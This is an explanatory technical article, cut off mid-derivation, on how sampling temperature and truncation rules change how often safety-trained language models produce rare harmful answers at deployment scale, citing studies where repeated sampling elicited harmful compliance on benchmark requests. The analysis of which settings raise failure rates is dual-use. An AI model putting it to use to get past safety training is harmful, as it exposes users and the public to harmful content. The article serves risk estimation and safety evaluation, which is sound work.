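# Sampling temperature, output diversity and rare harmful outputs at deployment scale

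## What sampling temperature is and why rare outputs matter at scale

Sampling temperature is a setting that controls how random a language model's output is. The model writes one small piece of text at a time, picking each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A higher temperature makes those probabilities more even and a lower one makes them less even, so developers raise it when they want varied answers and lower it when they want predictable ones. Temperature also changes how often the model produces the kind of answer its developers tried to train out of it. A single user may never notice the difference, but for a service that handles billions of messages a day, it can mean thousands more or fewer harmful answers.

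### Tokens, scores and the softmax

The small pieces of text are tokens: short words, fragments of longer words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given a prompt and whatever text it has produced so far, the model computes a number for every token in the vocabulary. These numbers are its scores (the technical literature says "logits"), and they can be positive or negative. A function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. With temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

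$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $z_i$ is the token's score and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In words: divide every score by $T$, exponentiate, and rescale so that the results add up to one. The software then draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it.

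Suppose a user asks for something the model should refuse and, for simplicity, only three tokens could start the answer. "I" would lead to "I can't help with that", "Sorry" to an apology, and "Sure" to the model doing what the user asked. The model gives these tokens scores of 6, 4 and 0, respectively.

| Opening token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 6 | 98.2% | 87.9% | 70.5% |
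| "Sorry" | 4 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| "Sure" | 0 | 0.0006% | 0.22% | 3.5% |

At $T = 1$, dividing by $T$ changes nothing, and about one answer in 460 starts with "Sure". At $T = 2$ it is one in 28, and at $T = 0.5$ one in 166,000. Over the same range, the most likely token's probability only varies between 71% and 98%. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$, so halving the temperature squares the ratio, which changes a ratio far from 1 much more than one close to 1.

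The table covers only one token, though, and a real answer has hundreds. The chance of a harmful answer can't be read directly from the bottom row, because an answer that opens with "Sure" can still turn out harmless, and one that opens with an apology can still go on to give the instructions.

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. Always choosing that token is called greedy decoding, and it is what people normally mean by "temperature zero", since the formula would require dividing by zero. A very large $T$ makes all tokens nearly equally likely, and the text becomes nonsense.

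### Top-p and min-p

Many systems discard the least probable tokens before sampling, which is called truncation. The two truncation rules that matter most here are top-p and min-p.

Top-p keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, then rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. With a threshold of 0.99 in the example, top-p removes "Sure" at $T = 1$, where "I" and "Sorry" together hold 99.8% of the probability, but keeps it at $T = 2$, where they hold only 96.5%.

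Min-p instead keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's. With a fraction of 0.02, the cut-off at $T = 1$ is about 1.8%, which excludes "Sure". At $T = 2$ the cut-off falls to 1.4%, which includes "Sure" again.

Both calculations assume that the software applies the temperature before truncating. Some software truncates first, which removes "Sure" before the temperature can raise its probability. In either order, truncation can set a rare token's probability to exactly zero, which no temperature above zero does.

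### Why an aligned model still fails now and then

An aligned model here means one that its developers have trained to refuse harmful requests and to avoid harmful conduct of its own, such as deceiving users or sabotaging a task. In a common training method, the model generates answers, a second model that has learned human preferences scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This training makes harmful answers less probable but does not eliminate them.

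Rare failures can remain after training mainly because this kind of training learns from the answers it samples. A failure that occurs once in a million answers will seldom appear during training, so training does little to make it rarer. The softmax is also part of the reason, since an exponential is never zero and every sequence of tokens therefore keeps some probability. That is a weak argument on its own, because the same is true of every possible page of gibberish, and nobody worries about those.

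In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how likely safety-trained models still are to give harmful answers. They gave five such models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, in plain wording and without a jailbreak (a prompt engineered to defeat the safety training). One request was for instructions on writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 answers at $T = 1$. An automatic judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

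Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave one greedy answer to each. With 10,000 samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. The rate rose from 1.6% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the most robust of the five models. Llama-3.2-1B, the least robust, went from 16.6% to 99.5%. More sampling can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that.

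These pairs of numbers don't isolate the effect of raising the temperature from zero to one, because one column gives the model a single try and the other gives it 10,000. Most of the jump could come from the extra tries. The judge's errors could also inflate the second column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, then 10,000 answers would produce at least one false alarm for 63% of the requests, even from a model that never failed. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge is a good deal more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers. All five models are small and open, so the percentages don't carry over to a large commercial chatbot, but the pattern does. Some requests look safe after one answer and turn out not to be after several thousand.

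### The prompt that arrives and the answer that comes out

A deployed model produces a harmful answer when two chance events both happen. Someone has to send a particular prompt, and the sampling procedure has to select a harmful answer to it. Each event is described by a separate quantity.

The harm probability belongs to a single prompt. It is the chance that one answer sampled for that prompt counts as harmful according to some judge, meaning a classifier or a model that gives the verdict. For a prompt $c$, a sampled answer $x$ and a judge $h$ that returns 1 for harmful and 0 otherwise,

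$$q(c) = \Pr\,[\,h(x, c) = 1\,]$$

where the randomness comes only from the sampling of $x$. Angell and colleagues call the same quantity query-risk. It depends on the model and the prompt, and also on the temperature, the truncation rule and the judge's threshold, so a harm probability quoted without those settings is hard to interpret.

The deployment rate belongs to a whole service. It is the harm probability averaged over the prompts that users really send:

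$$p = \sum_c D(c)\, q(c)$$

where $D(c)$ is the share of traffic that consists of prompt $c$.

Two services can have the same deployment rate of harmful outputs but respond very differently to a change in temperature, and an operator who knows only the rate can't tell which kind they are running. Suppose one in every 100 messages to the first service asks for something harmful, and the model complies with one in 10,000 of those. Its deployment rate is one in a million, and because the failures come from unlucky draws, a different temperature could change their number a great deal. In the second service, one message in a million contains a phrasing that defeats the safety training every time, and all other messages are safe. Its deployment rate is also one in a million, but lowering the temperature would do next to nothing, because the harmful answer comes out almost regardless of the draw.

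Temperature directly affects only the answers, although in long conversations the model's earlier answers become part of the next prompt. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has a fixed answer, at least in principle, so its probability of producing harm is either 0 or 1, and the only remaining randomness is in which prompts arrive. Safety testing has also concentrated on prompts. Angell and colleagues point out that most existing evaluations search for dangerous prompts, or assemble large and varied sets of them, and then sample one or a few answers to each.

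### Rate times volume

The more messages a model handles, the lower its rate of harmful outputs has to be. OpenAI (2025) reported in July 2025 that users sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, over 330 million of them from the United States. The United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* gives this as roughly 29,000 messages a second and the number of weekly users at the time as more than 700 million.

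The service has grown since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from the end of September, gives 1.2 billion weekly users but no message count. If each of them sent as many messages as the average user did in mid-2025, the daily total would be around 4.3 billion. It could be higher, because people tend to use the product more as they get used to it. In a sample of accounts opened since October 2025, OpenAI found that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Because the 4.3 billion is an extrapolation, the calculations here use the published 2.5 billion, which is probably too low by now.

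The expected number of harmful answers is the deployment rate times the number of answers, $pN$. If each message gets one answer, a rate of one in a million across 2.5 billion messages a day gives 2,500 harmful answers daily. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to argue that failures this rare are still worth measuring.

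For some harms the count matters less than whether the thing happens at all. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer among $N$ is

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

because $(1-p)^N$ is the chance that every one of them is harmless. For small $p$ this is very close to $1 - e^{-pN}$.

| Deployment rate | Expected per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Expected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
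| 1 in a million | 2,500 | practically certain | 912,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 2.5 | 92% | about 910 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.25 | 22% | about 91 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.025 | 2.5% | about 9 |

It is easy to run the two formulas together, because they give nearly the same number as long as $pN$ is well below one. They separate after that. With a million queries a day and a rate of one in a million, the expected count is exactly one, but the chance of seeing at least one is about 63%. The missing 37% are the days with no harmful answer, and other days with two or three make up for them. (Angell and colleagues slip on this in a footnote, where they treat the two quantities as approximately equal in exactly this case. Nothing else in their argument depends on it.)

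The formula can also be used to find the rate of harmful answers that would meet a chosen risk limit. A deployer who wanted no more than a 1% chance of even one harmful answer on a given day, at 2.5 billion messages, would need a rate of about four per trillion messages. That standard may be absurd for rude language, but it seems less so for usable instructions on making a weapon, so it makes sense to work out a separate rate for each kind of harm.

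The weak assumption here is that failures are independent. The expected count $pN$ is correct without it, but the formula for the chance of at least one failure depends on it. Real traffic comes in clusters, because when somebody posts a phrasing that causes failures, thousands of people try it the same afternoon. Two services with the same yearly average can therefore have very different patterns, with one failing at a steady, low rate and the other having a few very bad days separated by long periods with few failures.

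This arithmetic is easy once $p$ is known, but a deployer usually doesn't know it. To choose a temperature, they need to know how the rate of harmful outputs in deployment changes with the setting, which requires knowing how much of that rate comes from unlucky draws and how much from prompts that produce a harmful output every time. They also have to estimate the rate before release, from a test that is tiny compared with deployment traffic. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* notes that an evaluation might cover thousands of examples while the deployed model handles billions of queries a day, and that a jailbreak that fails in all of several thousand test attempts may still succeed around the millionth.

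## How temperature changes the chance of a harmful output

Suppose that a prompt leaves a model only two options, refusing or complying, and that the first token of the answer decides between them. By the earlier formula for the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, the odds of complying, meaning the probability of complying divided by the probability of refusing, are then

$$\text{odds at } T = e^{(z_{\text{comply}} - z_{\text{refuse}})/T} = (\text{odds at } T = 1)^{1/T}$$

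Taking logarithms turns the power into a division, so temperature divides the log-odds by $T$. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) proves the same rule for any two outcomes whose probabilities temperature rescales together.

When the odds at $T = 1$ are a power of ten, sampling at temperature $T$ divides the exponent by $T$. Odds of $10^{-6}$ at $T = 1$ become $10^{-3}$ at $T = 2$, $10^{-5}$ at $T = 1.2$ and about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ at $T = 0.7$.

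The effect is large even among common default temperatures. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) lists some defaults as of July 2026: 0.6 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.8 for llama.cpp (a popular program for running open models) and 1.0 in the API references of OpenAI and Anthropic. A harmful output with a one-in-a-million chance at 1.0 has a chance of about one in 30 million at 0.8 and one in 10 billion at 0.6. On prompts of this kind, the same model could fail 10,000 times as often in one product as in another, even if both developers kept a common default.

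### Many rare openings

A model can start to comply in many different ways. Suppose that at $T = 1$ there are 1,000 harmful openings with a probability of $10^{-9}$ each, or $10^{-6}$ in total, and that a single refusal has nearly all the remaining probability. The log-odds rule applies to each opening separately, so at $T = 2$ the probability of each rises to about $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and their total rises to about 3%.

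| Harmful openings at T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 1.2 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, with probability 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% |
| 1,000, with probability 10⁻⁹ each | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |

In general, if $K$ equally likely openings share total odds of $o$, their combined odds at temperature $T$ are

$$K \left(\frac{o}{K}\right)^{1/T} = K^{\,1 - 1/T}\, o^{1/T}$$

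The factor $K^{1-1/T}$ is greater than one above $T = 1$ and less than one below it, so moving the temperature away from 1 in either direction changes the probability of a spread-out tail more than that of a concentrated one.

A harm probability measured at one temperature therefore doesn't determine the probability at another. Angell and colleagues can estimate harm probabilities of around $10^{-4}$ for single prompts. Raising the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 1.2$ would multiply a probability of $10^{-4}$ by about 5 if the prompt has one harmful opening and by about 15 if it has 1,000.

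The same factor applies to refusals. If the model had 1,000 equally likely ways to refuse and one way to comply, raising the temperature would favor refusals more than the log-odds rule suggests. The effect depends on which side has more variety, and refusals seem to have little. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B refused 91 harmful prompts under greedy decoding, and 87 of the refusals began "I'm sorry, but I". This is weak evidence, because greedy decoding shows only the most likely refusal to each prompt.

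Departing from the usual refusal opening also does not usually lead to compliance. At $T = 2$, 43% of the same model's samples departed from the greedy opening within the first four tokens, but about 93% of the complete answers were refusals.

### The slope for whole answers

A more general result doesn't depend on the first token. It holds exactly for sequence-level tempering, which raises the probability of each whole answer to the power $1/T$ and then rescales the results so they sum to 1. Deployed software doesn't use this method, because the rescaling needs a sum over every possible answer, but the mathematics is simplest for it.

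Write $b = 1/T$, and let $p(y)$ be the probability of answer $y$ at $T = 1$. The tempered probability is $p(y)^b / Z(b)$, where $Z(b)$ is the sum of $p(y)^b$ over all answers. Let $Z_H(b)$ be the same sum over the harmful answers only. Then

$$\log P_b(\text{harm}) = \log Z_H(b) - \log Z(b)$$

The derivative of $p(y)^b$ with respect to $b$ is $p(y)^b \log p(y)$. The derivative of $\log Z(b)$ is therefore the sum of $p(y)^b \log p(y)$ divided by $Z(b)$, which is just the average of $\log p(y)$ under the tempered distribution. (This is a standard result in statistical physics, and Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove it for the softmax.) The same step applied to $Z_H(b)$ gives the average over harmful answers alone, so

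$$\frac{d}{db} \log P_b(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_b[\log p(y) \mid y \text{ harmful}] - \mathbb{E}_b[\log p(y)]$$

The slope is the mean log-probability of harmful answers minus the mean log-probability of all answers. When harmful answers have the lower mean, the slope is negative, so the chance of a harmful answer rises as the temperature rises and $b$ falls.

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, prove that for any score given to answers, the derivative of the average score equals the score's covariance with the log-probability. Scoring harmful answers 1 and all others 0, then dividing by the probability of harm, gives the formula above. They also tested the relationship on competition mathematics problems, using artificial scores that they correlated with log-probability to different degrees. The effect of sharpening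 the distribution grew roughly in line with the covariance. They didn't test harmfulness, but the proof applies to any score.

The table above shows how steeply the chance of a harmful output rises with temperature. In the first row, a single harmful opening has a probability of $10^{-6}$, or a log-probability of $-13.8$, while the typical answer, a near-certain refusal, has a log-probability close to zero. In the second row, the harmful openings each have a probability of $10^{-9}$, or a log-probability of $-20.7$. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.01 increases the chance of a harmful output by about 15% in the first row and 23% in the second.

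A harmful answer can be the model's most likely answer. For example, a user might ask for a text that the model has memorised word for word but shouldn't reproduce. Suppose that at $T = 1$ the model recites the text with a probability of 10% and otherwise refuses. If the refusal has 1,000 equally likely wordings, each has a probability of 0.09%, so the recitation is the most likely single answer. Lowering the temperature to $T = 0.5$ raises the recitation's probability to 93%, and raising it to $T = 2$ cuts that probability to 1%.

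Length matters too, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A 20-token refusal averaging $-0.1$ per token has a log-probability of $-2$, while 400 tokens of harmful instructions averaging $-0.3$ per token have a log-probability of $-120$. Sequence-level tempering would make long harmful answers far less likely at low temperatures, mostly because they are long.

### How token-by-token temperature differs

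Real systems apply temperature to one token at a time. Shih and colleagues (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call this "myopic", since the calculation at each step ignores what could follow. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) puts the difference in one line. With token-by-token temperature, the probability of an answer is

$$\frac{p(y)^b}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

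where $Z_t$ is the rescaling sum at position $t$ and depends on the text written so far. Sequence-level tempering divides every answer by the same number instead. The two agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every answer, which it generally isn't.

*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example in which the vocabulary has two tokens and answers are two tokens long. To apply it here, suppose the first token means either "refuse", with probability 0.6, or "comply", with probability 0.4. After "refuse", the two possible next tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. After "comply", each has probability 0.5. At $T = 0.5$, sequence-level tempering cuts the share of complying answers from 40% to 21%, while token-by-token temperature only cuts it to 31%. At $T = 2$, the shares rise to 48% and 45% respectively. Token-by-token temperature changes the share less in both cases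 because it adjusts the first token using only the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, without accounting for the probabilities of the tokens that follow.

Tomihari and Sato show that the gap depends on the spread of the possible continuations, which they measure with Rényi entropy. In the simplest case, complying has $K$ equally likely continuations and refusing has one. The sequence-level odds of complying are then $K^{1-1/T}$ times the token-level odds, the same factor as for the many openings above. At $T = 2$, token-by-token temperature raises the total probability of 1,000 harmful answers from $10^{-6}$ to 3% if they differ from the first token on, but only to 0.1% if they all begin with "Sure" and differ later. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du observe that low token-level temperatures favour tokens that lead to many individually unlikely endings, compared with sequence-level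 tempering. "Sure" may well be one of those tokens.

The slope formula also has a token-by-token version. The log-probability of an answer is now the sum over positions of $b\,\ell_t - \log Z_t$, where $\ell_t$ is the log-probability of the chosen token at $T = 1$. Differentiating each term as before gives

$$\frac{d}{db} \log P_b(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{E}_b\Big[\sum_t \big(\ell_t - \bar{\ell}_t\big) \,\Big|\, \text{harmful}\Big]$$

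where $\bar{\ell}_t$ is the average log-probability of the tokens that the model could have chosen at that position. Each position counts by how unusual the chosen token was compared with its alternatives there. A position where all the options are equally likely contributes nothing, however many options there are.

The same rarity at $T = 1$ can therefore come with very different sensitivity to temperature. Here are three prompts for which harm has a probability of about one in a million:

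| Route to the harmful answer | T = 0.7 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token with probability 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Ten forks, each with a 25% chance of the harmful side | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Twenty forks, each 50–50 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

Heating multiplies harm by 1,000 in the top row and leaves it unchanged in the bottom one.

Raising the temperature token by token can even have the opposite effect to the one the sequence-level formula predicts. To make a point about diversity, Skobelev and colleagues describe a model that stops at once with a probability of 0.4 and otherwise continues to one of 100 equally likely endings. Suppose that all the continued answers are harmful. Each has a probability of only 0.6%, far below the 40% for stopping, so sequence-level tempering at $T = 2$ raises the harmful share from 60% to 92%. Token-by-token temperature lowers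 it to 55%, because the only uneven choice is between stopping and continuing, and a higher temperature makes that choice more even.

A tester who knows the log-probability of a harmful answer at $T = 1$ can't find its log-probability at another temperature just by dividing by $T$. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, explains that the tester has to rescale the scores at each position separately. The tester doesn't have to run the model again to do this. The study computed its results for 29 decoding settings from the stored scores of a single pass.

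### Why very high temperatures can reduce coherent harm

A harmful answer usually has to make sense to do damage. At each position, tens of thousands of tokens would make no sense, and their combined probability is spread over more tokens than that of any other unlikely group. Suppose that 50,000 such tokens together have 0.1% of the probability at every position, that the odds of starting to comply are $10^{-6}$ at $T = 1$, and that a harmful answer then needs 200 more tokens, none of them nonsensical.

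| T | Starts to comply | 200 tokens without nonsense | Coherent harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | nearly 100% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 82% | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.1 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 37% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1.2 | 10⁻⁵ | 2% | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1.5 | 10⁻⁴ | practically zero | practically zero |

In the example, the chance of a coherent harmful output rises with temperature, peaks around $T = 1.1$ and then falls sharply. The exact position of the peak means little, because the example assumes that one odd token ruins the output. Models can recover from an odd token, which would move the peak to a higher temperature.

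Real models lose coherence at very different temperatures. La Rosa tested 13 open models without truncation on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Between $T = 0.7$ and $T = 1.3$, six of them lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy because more of their responses ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, and their share of wrong answers didn't rise. Training matters as well as the underlying model. Hermes-3-8B, which another group trained from the same base as Llama-3.1-8B, lost half as much accuracy as Llama-3.1-8B did.

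Other measurements may show the same effect. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that compliance with harmful requests was lowest at $T = 1$ and suggests incoherent output as a possible reason. In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report a hard mathematics problem that a small model solved in 2 of 1,024 attempts at $T = 0.7$ and in none at $T = 0.9$. This could be a case of a rare, coherent outcome becoming rarer at higher temperature, but the numbers are too small to be clear evidence. Even if the success rate stayed at 2 in 1,024, a run of 1,024 attempts would produce no solutions about 13% of the time.

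Raising the temperature until the model produces nonsense is not a practical safety measure, because it ruins useful answers as well as harmful ones. The effect matters more for interpreting test results. If a judge counts gibberish as "not harmful", a model can look safer at $T = 1.5$ than at $T = 1$ only because its answers have stopped making sense.

### A billion prompts

Traffic mixes prompts that the model nearly always refuses with a few that nearly always get past its training, and changing the temperature moves the probability of complying in opposite directions for the two groups. When the model either refuses or complies, lowering the temperature moves that probability towards 0% if it starts below 50%, and towards 100% if it starts above 50%.

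Suppose that a service receives a billion prompts. For 1,000 of them the compliance probability at $T = 1$ is 0.9, and for the rest it is $10^{-8}$. Applying the log-odds rule to each group gives the expected number of harmful answers:

| T | From the 1,000 vulnerable prompts | From all other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 988 | practically 0 | 988 |
| 1 | 900 | 10 | 910 |
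| 1.5 | 812 | 4,642 | 5,454 |

$T = 1$ is the safest of these settings. At $T = 0.5$, the model refuses fewer of the vulnerable prompts by chance than at $T = 1$, and with greedy decoding it refuses none of them. At $T = 1.5$, it refuses a few more of them, but ordinary prompts produce thousands of failures.

The minimum falls almost exactly at $T = 1$ only because of the numbers chosen, and it would move with the mix of prompts. Setting the temperature too high adds thousands of harmful answers in this example, while setting it too low adds at most 90. If the vulnerable prompts had a compliance probability of 0.6 instead, greedy decoding would be a worse mistake, producing 1,000 harmful answers compared with 610 at $T = 1$. If the probability were 0.4, greedy decoding would produce none.

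The best temperature depends on what else the operator has done about the prompts. If the operator found and blocked the 1,000 prompts, the remaining traffic would produce 10 harmful answers at $T = 1$ and practically none at $T = 0.5$, so the lower setting would then be better.

Mattei and Loureiro point out that a higher temperature always makes the softmax distribution more even for any one input. Averaged over many inputs, however, the proportions can become either more or less even.

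### What temperature alone can't do

The same outputs are possible at every temperature above zero. Skobelev and colleagues prove this for sequence-level tempering, assuming a finite vocabulary and a maximum length. The proof is that $p(y)^{1/T}$ is positive exactly when $p(y)$ is. The result also holds for token-by-token temperature, because the probability of an answer is a product of token probabilities, and a product of probabilities is positive exactly when all its factors are.

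Without truncation, the model can produce any harmful text that fits within the length limit, at any temperature above zero. Changing the temperature, for example from 1 to 0.1, therefore doesn't change which harmful answers are possible, although in practice computers round extremely small probabilities to zero. The theorem doesn't cover greedy decoding, which allows only one answer to each prompt.

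A harmful output can be possible but so unlikely that it is never seen. At 2.5 billion answers a day, an output with a probability of $10^{-15}$ per answer would occur about once in a thousand years. Whether it stays that rare depends on the number of answers and the temperature. If its low probability comes from a single token, raising $T$ from 1 to 1.5 increases that probability to $10^{-10}$, and the output would occur about every four days.

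### What truncation does to the tail

Unlike temperature, truncation can make an answer impossible. When it removes a token, the model can't produce any answer that needs that token at that position. For the prompt where a single token with a probability of $10^{-6}$ leads to harm, top-p with a threshold of 0.9 removes that token at $T = 1$, so it won't appear there however many samples are drawn.

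In the ten-fork prompt, by contrast, the harmful side of each fork has a 25% chance and the harmless side 75%. Top-p with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both, since the more likely token falls short of 90% on its own. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 also keeps both, because 25% is a third of 75%, well above the one-tenth cutoff. Truncation therefore leaves the harm probability at about one in a million, even though the two prompts give the same result in a test that only counts harmful answers at $T = 1$.

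Top-p sampling can even make a harmful output more likely. Suppose that each fork has a 70% chance of going to the harmless side, a 25% chance of going to the harmful side and a 5% chance of producing nonsense that would ruin the answer. Top-p removes the nonsense and rescales the rest, which raises the chance of the harmful side to 26.3%. The chance of taking the harmful side at all ten of ten forks then rises by two thirds.

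Truncation also removes unlikely refusals. In the traffic example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 or lower would remove the 10% chance of a refusal on the vulnerable prompts, so all 1,000 vulnerable prompts would get harmful answers. It would also eliminate the failures on ordinary prompts. Greedy decoding would give the same result.

High temperatures give some protection by turning harmful answers into nonsense, but a good truncation rule probably removes it. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had ten models write long texts and an automatic judge rate them from 1 to 10. At $T = 2$, the opening passages received ratings between 1 and 2 under plain sampling and under top-p. Under top-nσ, which keeps only tokens whose scores lie within a set number of standard deviations of the highest score, they received 5.1, compared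 with 5.2 at $T = 1$. The texts were stories and essays, but there is no obvious reason why a harmful answer that had already begun wouldn't benefit in the same way.

### Why the order matters

Top-p and min-p exclude tokens based on their probabilities. Temperature changes those probabilities, so the effect of top-p and min-p depends on whether the software applies temperature before or after this truncation. According to Roush and colleagues, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang apply temperature first, while llama.cpp truncates first.

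If temperature is applied before min-p, a higher temperature lets less likely tokens survive the filter. A token survives when $(p/p_{\max})^{1/T}$ is at least the chosen fraction $f$, which is the same as requiring $p/p_{\max} \geq f^{\,T}$ in the original probabilities. With $f = 0.1$, a token needs 10% of the top token's original probability at $T = 1$, 1% at $T = 2$, and 20% at $T = 0.7$.

Top-p is far more sensitive to temperature than min-p, because it keeps adding tokens until their combined probability reaches its threshold. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that each rule kept at a typical step. Between $T = 1$ and $T = 2$, the count rose from 1 to 14 for min-p and from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p. When temperature is applied first, top-p offers almost no protection at high temperatures, where the tail is most dangerous.

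If the software truncates before applying temperature, the same tokens survive at every temperature, and temperature only changes how probability is divided among them. The support theorem then applies to the truncated model, so changing the temperature cannot restore a removed token. With some truncation rules, the surviving tokens are the same even if temperature is applied first. Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens based only on their ranking, which temperature doesn't change. Top-nσ compares differences between scores with the scores' standard deviation, and dividing all scores by $T$ scales both equally. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proves the same property for a rule based on the steepest drop in the ranked scores.

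Applying the temperature before top-p can turn a gradual change into a jump. Suppose that a model refuses with a probability of 95% and starts with "Sure" with a probability of 5%, and that the top-p threshold is 0.9. At $T = 1$ the refusal alone meets the threshold, so top-p removes "Sure". As the temperature rises, the refusal's share shrinks, and at about $T = 1.34$ it drops below 90%. The probability of "Sure" then jumps from zero to 10%. A tester who tried only $T = 1$ and $T = 1.3$ would see no failures and could not tell from those results that "Sure" has a probability of about 11% at $T = 1.4$.

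Below $T = 1$, applying the temperature before top-p truncation can exclude tokens that truncating first would keep. *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves, calculates the threshold. With top-p at 0.9 and $T = 0.7$, a token needs a probability of only 82.3% to exclude all others if the temperature is applied first, rather than 90%. If a model refuses with a probability of 85% and says "Sure" otherwise, software that applies the temperature first will always refuse at these settings. Software that truncates first will keep both tokens and, after applying the temperature, start with "Sure" about 8% of the time.

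## How much diversity a higher temperature adds

A writer who asks for ten story ideas wants them to differ, and a program that makes a hundred attempts at a hard problem is no more likely to solve it if every attempt is the same. How much a higher temperature helps depends partly on what counts as different.

### Measuring diversity

The simplest measures count words. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers, divided by the total number, including repeats. Self-BLEU, a related measure, scores how much each answer's wording overlaps with the others', so a lower score means more variety.

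Other measures compare meanings. A separate model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The diversity score is the average distance between pairs of embeddings.

A third approach asks how many equally likely answers would be as varied as the model's actual output. If answer $y$ has probability $p(y)$, two independent samples match with probability $\sum_y p(y)^2$. The effective number of answers is

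$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_y p(y)^2}$$

which equals $K$ when there are $K$ equally likely answers. Skobelev and colleagues use this version. Others use $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy, $-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. It also equals $K$ for $K$ equally likely answers but gives rare answers more weight.

These measures can disagree even on four short answers. Suppose three models each suggest four things to do on a rainy afternoon:

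- Model A: "Read a good novel", "Curl up with a book", "Try some quiet reading", "Finish that paperback".
- Model B: "You could visit a museum", and the same sentence with "friend", "cinema" and "library".
- Model C: "Read a good novel" three times, and "Visit a museum" once.

| Model | Distinct words | Effective number of wordings | Effective number of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 4 | 1 |
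| B | 40% | 4 | 4 |
| C | 40% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Model A's outputs have by far the most varied vocabulary but contain only one idea. Models B and C get the same word score, although B's outputs contain four ideas and C's are mostly repetition.

The effective number also barely reflects rare outputs, so a model can be very repetitive by this measure and still have a long tail of rare answers. If a model outputs one city 90% of the time and 100 other cities 0.1% of the time each, its effective number of answers is 1.2 (or 2.2 with the entropy version), but ten thousand samples would almost certainly include all 101 cities.

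Gibberish scores well on most of these measures, so researchers usually report quality alongside diversity or count only the good answers.

### Why aligned models repeat themselves

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked GPT-5.5, at its default temperature, to name a random city in the world. The vast majority of the answers were "Valparaíso, Chile".

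One likely cause is the preference data used in alignment. Skobelev and colleagues review research in which human raters tended to favour the answers that a model already found more probable before alignment, even when the alternatives were equally correct. Training on such ratings makes common answers more common still. A standard form of this training rewards preferred answers and penalises the model for moving away from its original distribution $p_0$. Its ideal result is

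$$p^*(y) \propto p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that all answers are equally good, and that the raters' taste for the familiar adds $\alpha \log p_0(y)$ to the reward. Substituting this gives

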